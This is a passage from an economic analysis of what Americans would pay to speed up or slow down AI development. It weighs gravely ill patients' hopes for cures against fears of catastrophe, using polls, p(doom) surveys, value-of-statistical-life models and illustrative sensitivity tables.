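These models show how much risk a patient might accept, while willingness to pay measures how much money they would give up. People near death have good reason to spend freely on survival. Money is worth much less to people once they are dead, so someone who will probably die soon gives up little by spending it. The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser called this the "dead-anyway" effect.

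Suppose a woman with no heirs can pay for a slightly better chance of living through the year. The higher her risk of death, the more she should be willing to pay, because she is less likely to live to need the money. If her risk is 50 percent rather than 1 percent, she is about half as likely to need it, so she should be willing to pay about twice as much for the same improvement. At 90 percent, she should be willing to pay about ten times as much. A one-in-a-thousand improvement, worth $10,000 at the usual value of a statistical life, could then be worth about $100,000 to her, but she can't pay that if she has only $50,000. The effect is also weaker for people who want to leave their savings to their children, because they care what happens to the money after they die.

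Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Tomas Philipson used the same reasoning to explain heavy spending on care at the end of life, and added that patients value hope itself. A patient may live better for months because a cure seems possible, even if none ever comes. In 2012, Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues reported that about three-quarters of the cancer patients they surveyed preferred a treatment with some chance of long survival to one with a similar average benefit but less variation in outcomes.

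Faster AI looks like a gamble of that kind, with a small chance of a very large gain. A hopeful patient might value it more than the average gain in years would suggest. But the cancer patients were choosing between gambles with only their own lives. A treatment that might also kill their families would be much less attractive, so the survey doesn't show that they would accept a higher p(doom) to get AI sooner.

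### Whether the cure would come in time

According to Häggström, Dario Amodei's vision for advanced AI centres on a century's worth of scientific progress in a decade. At that rate, a treatment that would otherwise be 20 years away could arrive in two. This is an extremely optimistic forecast from someone who runs a company that sells AI. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of human level would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to spread around the world.

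Who gains from faster AI depends on when a cure would arrive. If it arrives one year sooner, it saves the people who would have died in the final year of waiting. For someone with a constant yearly risk of death *q* and a cure due in *T* years, the chance of being one of them is (1 − *q*)^(*T* − 1) × *q*. The table gives this chance for four levels of risk. The first three roughly match Americans at 40, at 70 and in their mid-80s, and the last matches a gravely ill patient. The table leaves out any added risk of catastrophe.

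| Yearly risk of death | Cure due in 3 years | Cure due in 10 years | Cure due in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

If a cure is three years away, gravely ill patients gain by far the most from AI arriving a year sooner. But if it is ten years away, they gain only half as much as a healthy 40-year-old, because they will almost certainly die before the cure either way. The people who gain most are those whose yearly risk of death is about one divided by the number of years until the cure, which is 10 percent for a ten-year wait. If AI mainly speeds up discovery and trials take as long as ever, elderly people in fair health have the most reason to want AI sooner, rather than dying patients.

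In the example, speeding up AI by a year brings the cure forward by a year. If patients are waiting mainly for trials, factories or insurers, it might bring the cure forward by only a few months, and every figure in the table would shrink accordingly.

### What older Americans think about pace

Older Americans are more likely than young ones to say that AI is developing too fast, the opposite of what we would expect if they followed the logic of Bostrom's model. In early May, YouGov found that 79 percent of Americans aged 65 and older said so, compared with 64 percent of adults under 30. Three weeks later, YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of those 45 and older. Fox News (2026) also found in January that voters over 65 were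 more likely than those under 30 to think the use of AI was moving too fast.

The difference may come partly from the answers each poll offered. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found almost no age gap, with 61 to 65 percent of every age group saying AI was advancing too quickly. Pew let people say they were not sure, which YouGov's early May poll apparently did not. On a separate question about AI's effect on society, 21 percent of people aged 65 and older told Pew they were unsure, compared with 8 percent of those under 30. If the same shares were unsure about pace, about 80 percent of older people with an opinion would have said "too quickly", compared with 68 percent of younger ones, which is close to YouGov's result. Older people may lean towards "too fast" when they don't know.

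The September AP-NORC poll seems to show the opposite. The Los Angeles Times reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older. It gives no figures, and the concern could be about AI in general, although the preceding sentence is about pace. Young people seem to have become more worried. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that concern about AI was still rising among adults under 30, while for older groups most of the increase came in the two years after 2021. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had worsened most among young adults. The age gap that YouGov found in May may therefore have narrowed or reversed by September, but the available figures can't confirm it.

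Even a reversal wouldn't show that older people want faster AI for medical reasons. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 31 percent of the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945) were very concerned about AI, the lowest share among the four oldest generations. The share was 39 percent among both baby boomers and millennials. People in their eighties might worry less because they hope for a cure, or because they no longer have a job to lose.

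Americans in general connect AI with medical progress. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 71 percent of adults thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that Americans expected AI to benefit medical advances. But the companies may not succeed, and a breakthrough could come too late to help the person answering the survey.

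When Pew asked how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, only 17 percent of people aged 65 and older expected a positive effect, the lowest share of any age group. Another 28 percent expected a negative effect and 29 percent were unsure. Some may not have expected to live another 20 years. Few of them have much experience of AI. About 23 percent use chatbots, compared with 66 percent of adults under 30, and only 11 percent use them for medical advice. Bostrom's argument assumes that superintelligence could restore old people's health. Most old people probably don't believe this, so their answers are a poor test of what they would want if they did.

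### How many people stand to gain

About 3 million people die in the United States each year, about one for every 90 adults. At that rate, about 24 people in a sample the size of AP-NORC's, with 2,140 respondents, would die within a year, about five of them from cancer. The real number is probably lower, because very sick people are less likely to answer surveys. Many of those 24 also wouldn't know that they were about to die. A general poll can't measure the views of so few people, and a survey that recruited patients directly would be far more informative.

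Only about 1 percent of adults are in their last year of life, so dying patients can't make up most of the pro-speed minority if it is as large as the 8 percent AP-NORC found. They could if the true figure is closer to the 1 or 2 percent in the YouGov and Pew polls. Their families may make up a larger share. If each dying person had five close relatives who wanted a cure just as badly, patients and relatives together would be nearly 7 percent of adults.

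People 65 and older are a much larger group, at about 61 million, or 23 percent of adults, but at most a small share of them think AI is moving too slowly. Only 2 percent of all adults said so in YouGov's early May poll. Even if all of those people were 65 or older, they would make up only about 9 percent of that age group.

The number of people who hope for much longer lives is harder to estimate. In 2013, Pew asked Americans whether they would personally choose treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120 (*Living to 120 and Beyond*), and 38 percent said yes while 56 percent said no. About two-thirds thought most other people would say yes, so people may overestimate the demand for longer lives. If the 38 percent still holds, about 100 million American adults would like to live to 120. At most 8 percent of adults say AI is developing too slowly, so at least 30 percent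 would want the extra decades but not faster AI. Some of them may not expect AI to provide those decades, and others may think it will do so soon enough at its current pace.

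## How much would people who fear catastrophe pay for delay?

People who fear an AI catastrophe have their lives at stake, as gravely ill people do, but they expect to gain from delay instead of speed. Economists' usual methods value a one-year delay to such a person at anywhere from nothing to several hundred thousand dollars. The amount depends on their p(doom), the probability they give to catastrophe, and on how much they think a year's delay would lower it. Pollsters have often asked people for their p(doom) but have rarely, if ever, asked how much a delay would change it.

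### How high people put the risk

In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated a mean of 26 percent and a median of 15 percent. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of adults would say exactly zero.

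High answers pull the mean p(doom), 26 percent, well above the median of 15 percent. Half of adults answered 15 percent or less, so they contribute at most 7.5 points to the mean, and the other half must have averaged at least 37 percent. If payments rise in proportion to p(doom), one person at 50 percent would pay as much as fifty people at 1 percent combined.

AI researchers' estimates are lower but even more skewed. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). By the same arithmetic, the upper half of researchers averaged at least 27 percent.

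Wording affects researchers' answers too. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI of any kind was 5 percent. Different respondents were asked about one kind of AI catastrophe, humans losing control of AI, and their median estimate was 10 percent.

Specialists in forecasting are less worried than AI experts or the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. The public's median a year later was about 40 times the superforecasters'.

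Well-known individuals disagree even more. Rethink Priorities cites estimates of 2 percent from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3 percent from the philosopher Will MacAskill and over 90 percent from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and up to 20 percent from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei's estimate is 25 percent, but it is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

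People who come to hear about the danger estimate it to be much higher than the public does. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares polled 89 people at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The median estimate was about 50 percent before the talk and 70 percent after it. Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the figures. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on this book, so its median doesn't show how common such fears are.

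### How firm the beliefs are

Seven weeks before its June survey, Rethink Priorities had let people answer in words, and the results were very different. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that only 9 percent of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. In its June report, Rethink Priorities wrote that about two-thirds of those respondents had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". It didn't give a time frame, but the figure probably comes from the ten-year question.

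Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in seven weeks. The year 2100 is later than either of the April deadlines, which explains some of the difference. The answer format probably explains a good deal too, since a person who would tick "not at all likely" might write 1 or 5 percent when asked for a number. Rethink Priorities itself warned that answers could be very sensitive to how a pollster asks the question.

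Most respondents didn't seem very frightened. In April, 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and in June 68 percent did. Yet the median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15 percent, roughly fifteen times an American's lifetime risk of dying in a road accident. They may have been unusually calm about that risk, or not fully convinced of their own estimate. They may also have expected to die before 2100, when someone who was 40 in 2023 would be 117.

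Elsey and Moss also looked for signs that people were hiding their fears. They asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13 percent, while 9 percent said they thought so themselves. Some people may have hidden their fears to avoid seeming unhinged, or respondents may have overestimated other people's fears.

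Newer polls mostly use words instead of percentages. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll of 2,064 adults. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. The table also includes an earlier YouGov poll that Elsey and Moss cite and a recent Quinnipiac University poll.

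| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023 | Extinction from AI somewhat or very likely | 44% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, Oct 2025 | AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–Jun 2026 | Extinction from AI likely | 27% |
| Politico, Sep 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, Sep 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

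These shares can't all measure the same belief. A "moderate" risk could mean 5 percent to one person and 30 percent to another, and "concern" is even vaguer. Discussing a similar YouGov question, Elsey and Moss point out that people may say they are concerned because they think extinction is probable, because it would be terrible, or because they feel anxious.

The Politico poll contains the most extreme answers. Seventeen percent of adults called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. If "almost certain" meant 95 percent, the average p(doom) would be at least 16 percent, even if everyone else put the risk at zero.

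But many people may not mean these answers literally. In the Yahoo News survey, 63 percent thought AI would likely become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central reports that 61 percent in the same survey thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 percent must have called both likely. Both could be true, but few people who had thought about it for long would expect both.

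People also seldom name AI when asked what is most likely to cause human extinction. In an Existential Risk Observatory survey described by Rethink Priorities, Americans named, without prompting, the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100, and about 7 percent mentioned AI. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 4 percent picked AI from a list as the single most likely cause, while 42 percent picked nuclear war. Both surveys predate the alarming incidents of 2026, so the percentages for AI may be higher now.

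### From a risk of death to a sum of money

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) converts beliefs about risk into money using the usual value of $10 million per statistical life. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000 per person. This is more than the US economy produces per person in a year, about $85,000, but it protects all of a person's remaining life, about 40 years for the average American. If the danger would come within the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time at roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

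Jones compares this with Covid-19. In 2020 the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He uses the example to show that a country has already paid about that much to avoid deaths, without claiming that it was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but safety spending might remove only some of it. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk over the next decade. Half of that risk would remain no matter how much was spent, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. He treats the country as one typical person who gives up consumption for a better chance of survival, until another dollar is worth as much spent on safety as on consumption. In this model, the best amount to spend on safety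 is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

| Assumption that changes | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. In the last row it lowers the best amount, because less money does the job.

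Spending nothing is best if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. Jones writes this condition as *ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1. Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year but was zero in a third of the simulations.

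These GDP shares look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, more than the $100,000 that removing the entire risk would be worth. In his model, that spending only lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000. The equations in this March 2025 draft seem to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost covers all ten years too, *T* drops out of the condition and the product falls to 0.3, or about 0.4 without Jones's rounding. The first dollar spent then reduces the risk by an amount worth about 40 cents, so the best budget in the baseline is zero.

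The conclusion is different for people who are more afraid. With the cost corrected and everything else the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.4 percent, half the median AI researcher's estimate (which had no ten-year limit). It would also be worthwhile at 1 percent for someone who cared enough about future generations to value survival three times as much, as Jones assumes in one variation. The correction doesn't change the $100,000 value of removing a 1 percent risk.

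*The Economics of p(doom)* estimates a much larger payment for a larger risk. In its model, a typical person would give up at least 70 percent of their consumption every year to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction, partly because survivors would have plenty left after paying, thanks to enormous growth. Like Jones's figures, this estimate is based on assumptions about what people value rather than on asking them.

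### What a year's delay is worth

Jones's budget pays for safety work without slowing AI. To put a value on delay, a person also has to estimate how much of the risk it would remove. If *p* is their p(doom) and *k* is the share of it that a year's delay removes, the lower risk is worth *p* × *k* × $10 million to them. In Bostrom's examples, safety research might reduce the risk by anywhere from 1 percent to 50 percent a year. At those rates, someone with the public's median p(doom) of 15 percent would value a year's delay at between $15,000 and $750,000.

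People with a very high p(doom) may also think that a year's delay would make little difference. One way to allow for this is to assume that delay lowers the odds of catastrophe, the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it doesn't. A p(doom) of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. Reducing these by a tenth gives 89.1 to 1, which is still a 98.9 percent chance of doom. The table shows the value of a year's delay under each assumption.

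| p(doom) | Delay removes a tenth of the risk | Delay lowers the odds by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $48,000 |
| 15% | $150,000 | $129,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $263,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the right-hand column, someone almost certain of doom would pay about as much as someone who thinks it very unlikely. People who put the chance of doom near 50 percent have the most to gain from delay, because they think the outcome is still open. Someone at 99 percent might still pay a great deal for a thirty-year halt if they thought that was long enough to make AI safe.

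A person who thinks doom is certain at any pace would pay nothing for better odds, but might still pay to live longer. If AI is going to kill everyone soon after it arrives, a one-year delay gives each person another year of life, which Jones valued at about $250,000 in his earlier work on AI and growth. If someone puts the chance of doom at 15 percent and expects delay to do nothing for safety, the delay would still be worth up to $37,500 to them. None of these amounts subtracts what the person would lose by waiting a year for AI's benefits.

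The amount also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. The $10 million rate applies to a person's own risk of death, while the Rethink Priorities question covered the rest of the century. If a 15 percent risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, about 8 points would fall within the first 40 years. A middle-aged respondent thinking only of their own survival should therefore pay about half of what the table gives for 15 percent. Concern for children and grandchildren would raise that amount.

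Some people who take the danger seriously could even prefer speed. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", when humanity is advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. Faster growth might be the best response, because it would shorten this period. For someone who thinks this applies to AI, *k* is negative, and a higher p(doom) is a reason to pay more for speed.

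### What people could and would pay

The $10 million rate can't apply to large risks because nobody can pay more than they have. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a person with 40 years left will consume about $2.2 million. At the usual rate, removing a 25 percent risk of death would be worth more than that, at $2.5 million. Even the $150,000 in the table for a person at 15 percent is nearly three years' consumption. Few people could raise that much, so actual offers would be much smaller.

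In 1999 the risk researchers James Hammitt and John Graham found that when people are asked what they would pay for safety, the amounts usually rise far less than in proportion to the risk removed. Suppose someone offers $200 to cut their risk of death by one in 1,000 and $250 to cut it by one in 100. The first answer implies that a statistical life is worth $200,000, and the second implies $25,000. A pollster who asked only one of these questions would get a figure that looked precise but depended mostly on the size of the risk reduction in the question.

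Stated probabilities have a similar weakness. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed, also in 1999, that people often say 50 percent when they mean that they don't know. If one in ten respondents to the June 2023 survey did this, and would have said 5 percent after some thought, correcting their answers would lower the mean from 26 to 21.5 percent. It is also natural to write 1 percent for anything very unlikely. Someone who writes 1 percent but means one in 10,000 inflates the value of delay a hundredfold.

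No well-known survey seems to have asked people to pay for AI safety, or to give up a specific benefit for it. The Politico poll comes closest, because it made people choose between lower risk and the gains from more advanced AI. Forty-eight percent said AI was "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. 72news.ru lists what seem to be the shares choosing the pause in other countries, from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain.

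In that poll, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 15 percent saw such a risk but didn't choose the pause. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or doubted that a pause would help. Those who saw the risk and chose the pause accepted losing some unspecified benefits for an unspecified time, so we can't tell how much they would give up for delay.

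Elsey and Moss found that people who gave a higher chance of extinction within 50 years were more likely to support a pause on some kinds of AI research. But the oldest respondents supported the pause most, even though they were the least likely to think extinction was at all likely. Much of the public's wish for delay must therefore come from something other than fear of extinction. This fits the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about extinction performed poorly.

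In the poll for *The Argument*, 27 percent of registered voters said that extinction from AI was likely, and 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 percent thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, so only about 2 percent did both, or roughly 60 of the 3,008 respondents. Advocates of AI safety who gave money in the midterms presumably come from a group like this one.

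The other 25 percent may still value delay. An individual voter can't buy it, and can reasonably care more about prices or health care, on which candidates make definite promises. Some may also think politicians can't change the outcome. But if many of them would really give up a year's income to delay AI by a year, it is strange that so few rank AI among their top two issues.

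## What is the average willingness to pay for speed?

No survey has measured the average willingness to pay for speed, so any figure must come from assumptions about how many people have a stake in the pace of AI and how large their stakes are. Under the starting assumptions of the illustrative calculation here, American adults would pay an average of $150 for AI to arrive a year sooner, while the median adult would pay $100 for it to arrive a year later. Some small changes to the assumptions make the average negative, and some larger ones move it by thousands of dollars.

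### What a year is worth to one person

A year's speed can change how likely a person is to die, how much they earn and how much their assets are worth. Its value to them is

*v* = *L* × (*s* − *r*) + *y* + *a*

where *L* is the value of their life, *s* is the fall in their risk of death from earlier cures, *r* is the added risk that a catastrophe kills them, *y* is the change in their income and *a* is the change in the worth of their assets. The risks are the ones the person believes in, which may be wrong.

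The usual value for *L* is $10 million, which Jones calculates is about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. At that rate, a change of one in 100,000 in the risk of death is worth $100. Economists designed the method for changes of about that size. According to *Valuation of Health Risks*, public policies typically change individual risks by very small amounts. AI could change them much more. A 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe is a hundred times larger than one in 100,000, and a 5 percentage point increase in the chance of survival is five thousand times larger.

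### Six groups of adults

The starting assumptions divide adults into six groups whose sizes roughly match AP-NORC's September poll, with 8 percent wanting faster AI, 27 percent content with the current pace and 65 percent wanting it slower.

| Group | Share of adults | Value to each person | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 1% | +$100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Investors and developers | 2% | +$10,000 | +$200 |
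| Others who want speed | 5% | +$100 | +$5 |
| Content with the pace | 27% | $0 | $0 |
| Mildly cautious | 55% | −$100 | −$55 |
| Fearful | 10% | −$10,000 | −$1,000 |
| All adults | 100% | | +$150 |

Each gravely ill person expects that speeding up AI by a year would improve their chance of survival by 5 percentage points. That is about right for someone with a 50 percent yearly risk of death if a cure is four years away and has an 80 percent chance of working. Under the formula, this improvement is worth $500,000 per person, which would add $5,000 to the mean. But few people have $500,000, so the table caps what each person can pay at $100,000, and the group adds only $1,000.

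The fearful expect speeding up AI by a year to raise their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, each of them would pay $10,000 to avoid this, which lowers the average willingness to pay for speed by $1,000. That exactly offsets the $1,000 the gravely ill add to the average, although there are ten times as many fearful people as gravely ill ones.

The result depends on the investors and developers, without whom the mean would be minus $50. An asset that pays off a year sooner is worth about 5 percent more to someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, so an investor with $200,000 in AI shares would gain $10,000. That figure is generous for the group as a whole, since many developers want AI to slow down and some investors would lose from a race.

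The $100 for the mildly cautious is the least certain figure, and it also sets the median. It corresponds to a net added risk of death of one in 100,000. A March 2026 survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, indirectly supports a small amount. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents were excited about AI, 23 percent were concerned and 35 percent were both. People with mixed feelings might not pay much to speed AI up or slow it down. But Fathom's respondents didn't put a price on a year's delay, and the true figure could be $10 or $1,000.

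### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. In the rows that change the size of the fearful group, the mildly cautious group grows or shrinks to make up the difference.

| Assumption changed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$150 | −$100 |
| Fearful expect an added risk of 0.05% | +$650 | −$100 |
| Fearful expect an added risk of 0.2% | −$850 | −$100 |
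| Fearful expect an added risk of 1% | −$8,850 | −$100 |
| Fearful are 5% of adults | +$645 | −$100 |
| Fearful are 20% of adults | −$840 | −$100 |
| Half of the gravely ill are content with the pace | −$350 | −$100 |
| Cure is ten years away for the gravely ill | −$772 | −$100 |
| Mildly cautious would pay $1,000 | −$345 | −$1,000 |
| 10% of adults, now mildly cautious, would pay $5,000 to protect their jobs | −$340 | −$100 |
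| Value of life is $14.2 million | −$270 | −$100 |
| Nobody can pay more than $50,000 | −$350 | −$100 |
| No limit on payments | +$4,150 | −$100 |
| Compensation for those who want AI slower | −$4,070 | −$500 |
| Compensation for those who want AI faster | +$4,170 | −$100 |
| Payments weighted by what people can afford | −$30 | −$100 |

The mean is zero when the fearful expect an added risk of 0.115 percent, barely more than the starting assumption. No poll could measure people's beliefs that precisely. The starting figure is also low for people with a high p(doom). Someone with a p(doom) of 15 percent who thought a year's delay would remove a tenth of the danger would expect a change of 1.5 percentage points, fifteen times the starting figure. The mean is already minus $8,850 in the row for 1 percent, which is a smaller risk than that person expects.

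Doubling the number of fearful people lowers the mean as much as doubling the risk they expect, until the payment limit applies. If 2 percent of adults expected an added risk of 1 percent, they would lower the mean by $2,000, as much as 20 percent of adults expecting 0.1 percent. Polls in which respondents call extinction "likely" are therefore difficult to use. A poll could greatly overstate how many people are afraid and still understate how much they lower the mean, if the few who are afraid expect a much larger risk.

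A higher value of life favours delay in this example, although both sides are trying to save lives. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Using the newer figure raises the amount each fearful person would pay to $14,200. The amount for the gravely ill stays the same, because they had already reached the $100,000 limit.

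The job-loss row uses the income part of the formula. It assumes that 10 percent of adults are in the same position as the worker described earlier, who estimates a one-in-four chance of losing $20,000 a year. These adults may never think about extinction, but they lower the mean willingness to pay by $500, half as much as the fearful do.

### Beliefs and facts

A person's willingness to pay depends on what they believe, so the mean isn't an estimate of what a faster pace would do to people. If a year's speed added 0.1 percent to everyone's risk of death, all six groups would bear that risk, whether they feared it or not. If they all came to believe this and nothing else changed, the median would fall to minus $10,100 and the mean to minus $8,750. The mean would fall less than the median, mainly because the fearful already believe it and their figure wouldn't change, but also because the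 gravely ill would still offer everything they could.

Optimism could change the figures just as much. A healthy 40-year-old has about a 0.2 percent chance of dying in a given year. If they were sure that AI would eventually cure everything that might kill them, getting the cures a year sooner would be worth up to $20,000 to them. If all the mildly cautious and the contented believed this, the median would be at least $19,900. Their answers to pollsters suggest that they don't expect such cures, or that they expect the harms of AI to outweigh them.

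Basing the average on people's own beliefs leaves them to judge their own lives, but it gives a careful estimate and a passing fear the same weight. Using experts' beliefs instead would avoid that, but the average would no longer be what the public would pay, and it would depend on which experts were chosen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did.

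### The limit on what people can pay

Without the $100,000 limit, the mean rises from $150 to $4,150. The limit affects the gravely ill so much because they have the largest stake per person. It would affect the fearful only if they expected an added risk of more than 1 percent. If everyone in both groups offered the full $100,000, each person would count equally, and the fearful would together count for ten times as much as the gravely ill because there are ten times as many of them.

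Limiting each person's answer to the money they have makes the answers realistic. If the people who gain from a faster pace are supposed to be able to compensate those who lose, they need to have the money. When a patient with $100,000 says that treatment is worth $500,000, counting the full amount adds $400,000 that nobody could collect to the total.

But the limit also makes a poor patient's life count for less than a rich patient's, even if both want to live just as much. It is somewhat arbitrary, because relatives often help pay. If five relatives of each patient added $20,000 apiece, every patient could offer $200,000 and the mean would rise to $1,150. The country could afford far more than its patients can. Paying the full $500,000 for each gravely ill person would cost $5,000 per adult, about a tenth of what an American consumes in a year.

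Government agencies avoid the problem by using a standard value of life. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) set the value at $9.6 million for the department's analyses with a base year of 2015. An agency doesn't check whether a driver saved by a new guardrail could have paid for it. If governments treated the pace of AI the same way, the gravely ill would each count for the full $500,000.

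That approach raises the question of whether every life should have the same value whatever its length. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Consumer Product Safety Commission had proposed valuing a child's life at twice the adult figure. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

The $10 million figure assumes about 40 more years of life, valued at $250,000 a year. But many gravely ill people are old, and a cure might give them only ten more years. Their 5-percentage-point better chance of survival would then be worth $125,000 instead of $500,000, and removing the payment limit would raise the mean only to $400 instead of $4,150. So most of the large positive average in the table depends on AI giving very sick people roughly as many more years as an ordinary person has left.

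### Paying or being paid

Willingness to accept is often higher than willingness to pay. Horowitz describes the typical experiment in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*. One person gets a coffee mug and names a price for giving it back, while another says what they would pay for one. The sellers usually ask for substantially more than the buyers offer. Researchers find similar gaps for safety. Guria, Leung and colleagues (2005) write in *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* that empirical studies commonly find large disparities between values of life based on the two measures.

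Suppose people would need five times as much in compensation as they would pay. The gravely ill would then need $500,000, the fearful $50,000 and the mildly cautious $500. The figure for the gravely ill is the same as the formula gives without a payment limit. Investors' gains are already money, so their figure stays the same. The mean is minus $4,070 if those who want AI slower must be compensated for a faster pace, and plus $4,170 if those who want it faster must be compensated for going without the faster pace.

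The difference comes from the choice of starting point. If society starts at the present pace and considers a faster one, the people who want the change would together pay $1,205 per adult, but those who don't would need $5,275 per adult in compensation, so the proposal fails. If society starts at the faster pace and considers going back, the people who want to go back would together pay $1,055 per adult, but the others would need $5,225, so that proposal fails too.

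Economists call the comparison of winners' and losers' money the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test. In *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, Hammitt (2015) points out that the test is ambiguous when its two halves conflict in this way. A large gap between the two measures makes a conflict more likely. He thinks it is more useful to ask directly whether the benefits to some people justify the harms to others than to hide that question in a technical debate about measurement.

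His advice fits the pace of AI well, because the gains and losses fall on different people. Measuring one side by the compensation it would need and the other by what it could afford to pay gives the first side an advantage of thousands of dollars per adult.

### Large fortunes and trimmed averages

The six groups don't include anyone very rich, and adding a few billionaires could change the dollar average by more than millions of ordinary people do. Suppose ten people each own $80 billion in AI shares that would gain 5 percent if AI arrived a year sooner. Each would gain $4 billion, for a total of $40 billion, or about $150 for every American adult. The mean would double to $300. If the same ten people would instead each pay $4 billion for AI to arrive a year later, the mean would fall to zero. The 55 percent of adults who are mildly cautious lower the mean by only $55.

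A random poll would almost certainly miss all ten, so even a well-designed survey of what people would pay could get the mean wrong by $150 or more.

These gains arguably should count in full, because they are real and a billionaire could use some of the money to compensate other people. But much of the gain might come at other people's expense. If AI shares rise because companies expect to replace workers with cheaper software, the mean should also include the workers' losses. It overstates the total benefit if it counts the shareholders' gains but treats the workers as mildly cautious people with $100 at stake.

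A trimmed mean reduces the influence of extreme values by leaving out the same share of people at the top and the bottom before averaging the rest. For the six groups, without the billionaires, trimming gives these results:

| Share left out at each end | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|
| None | +$150 |
| 0.01% | +$141 |
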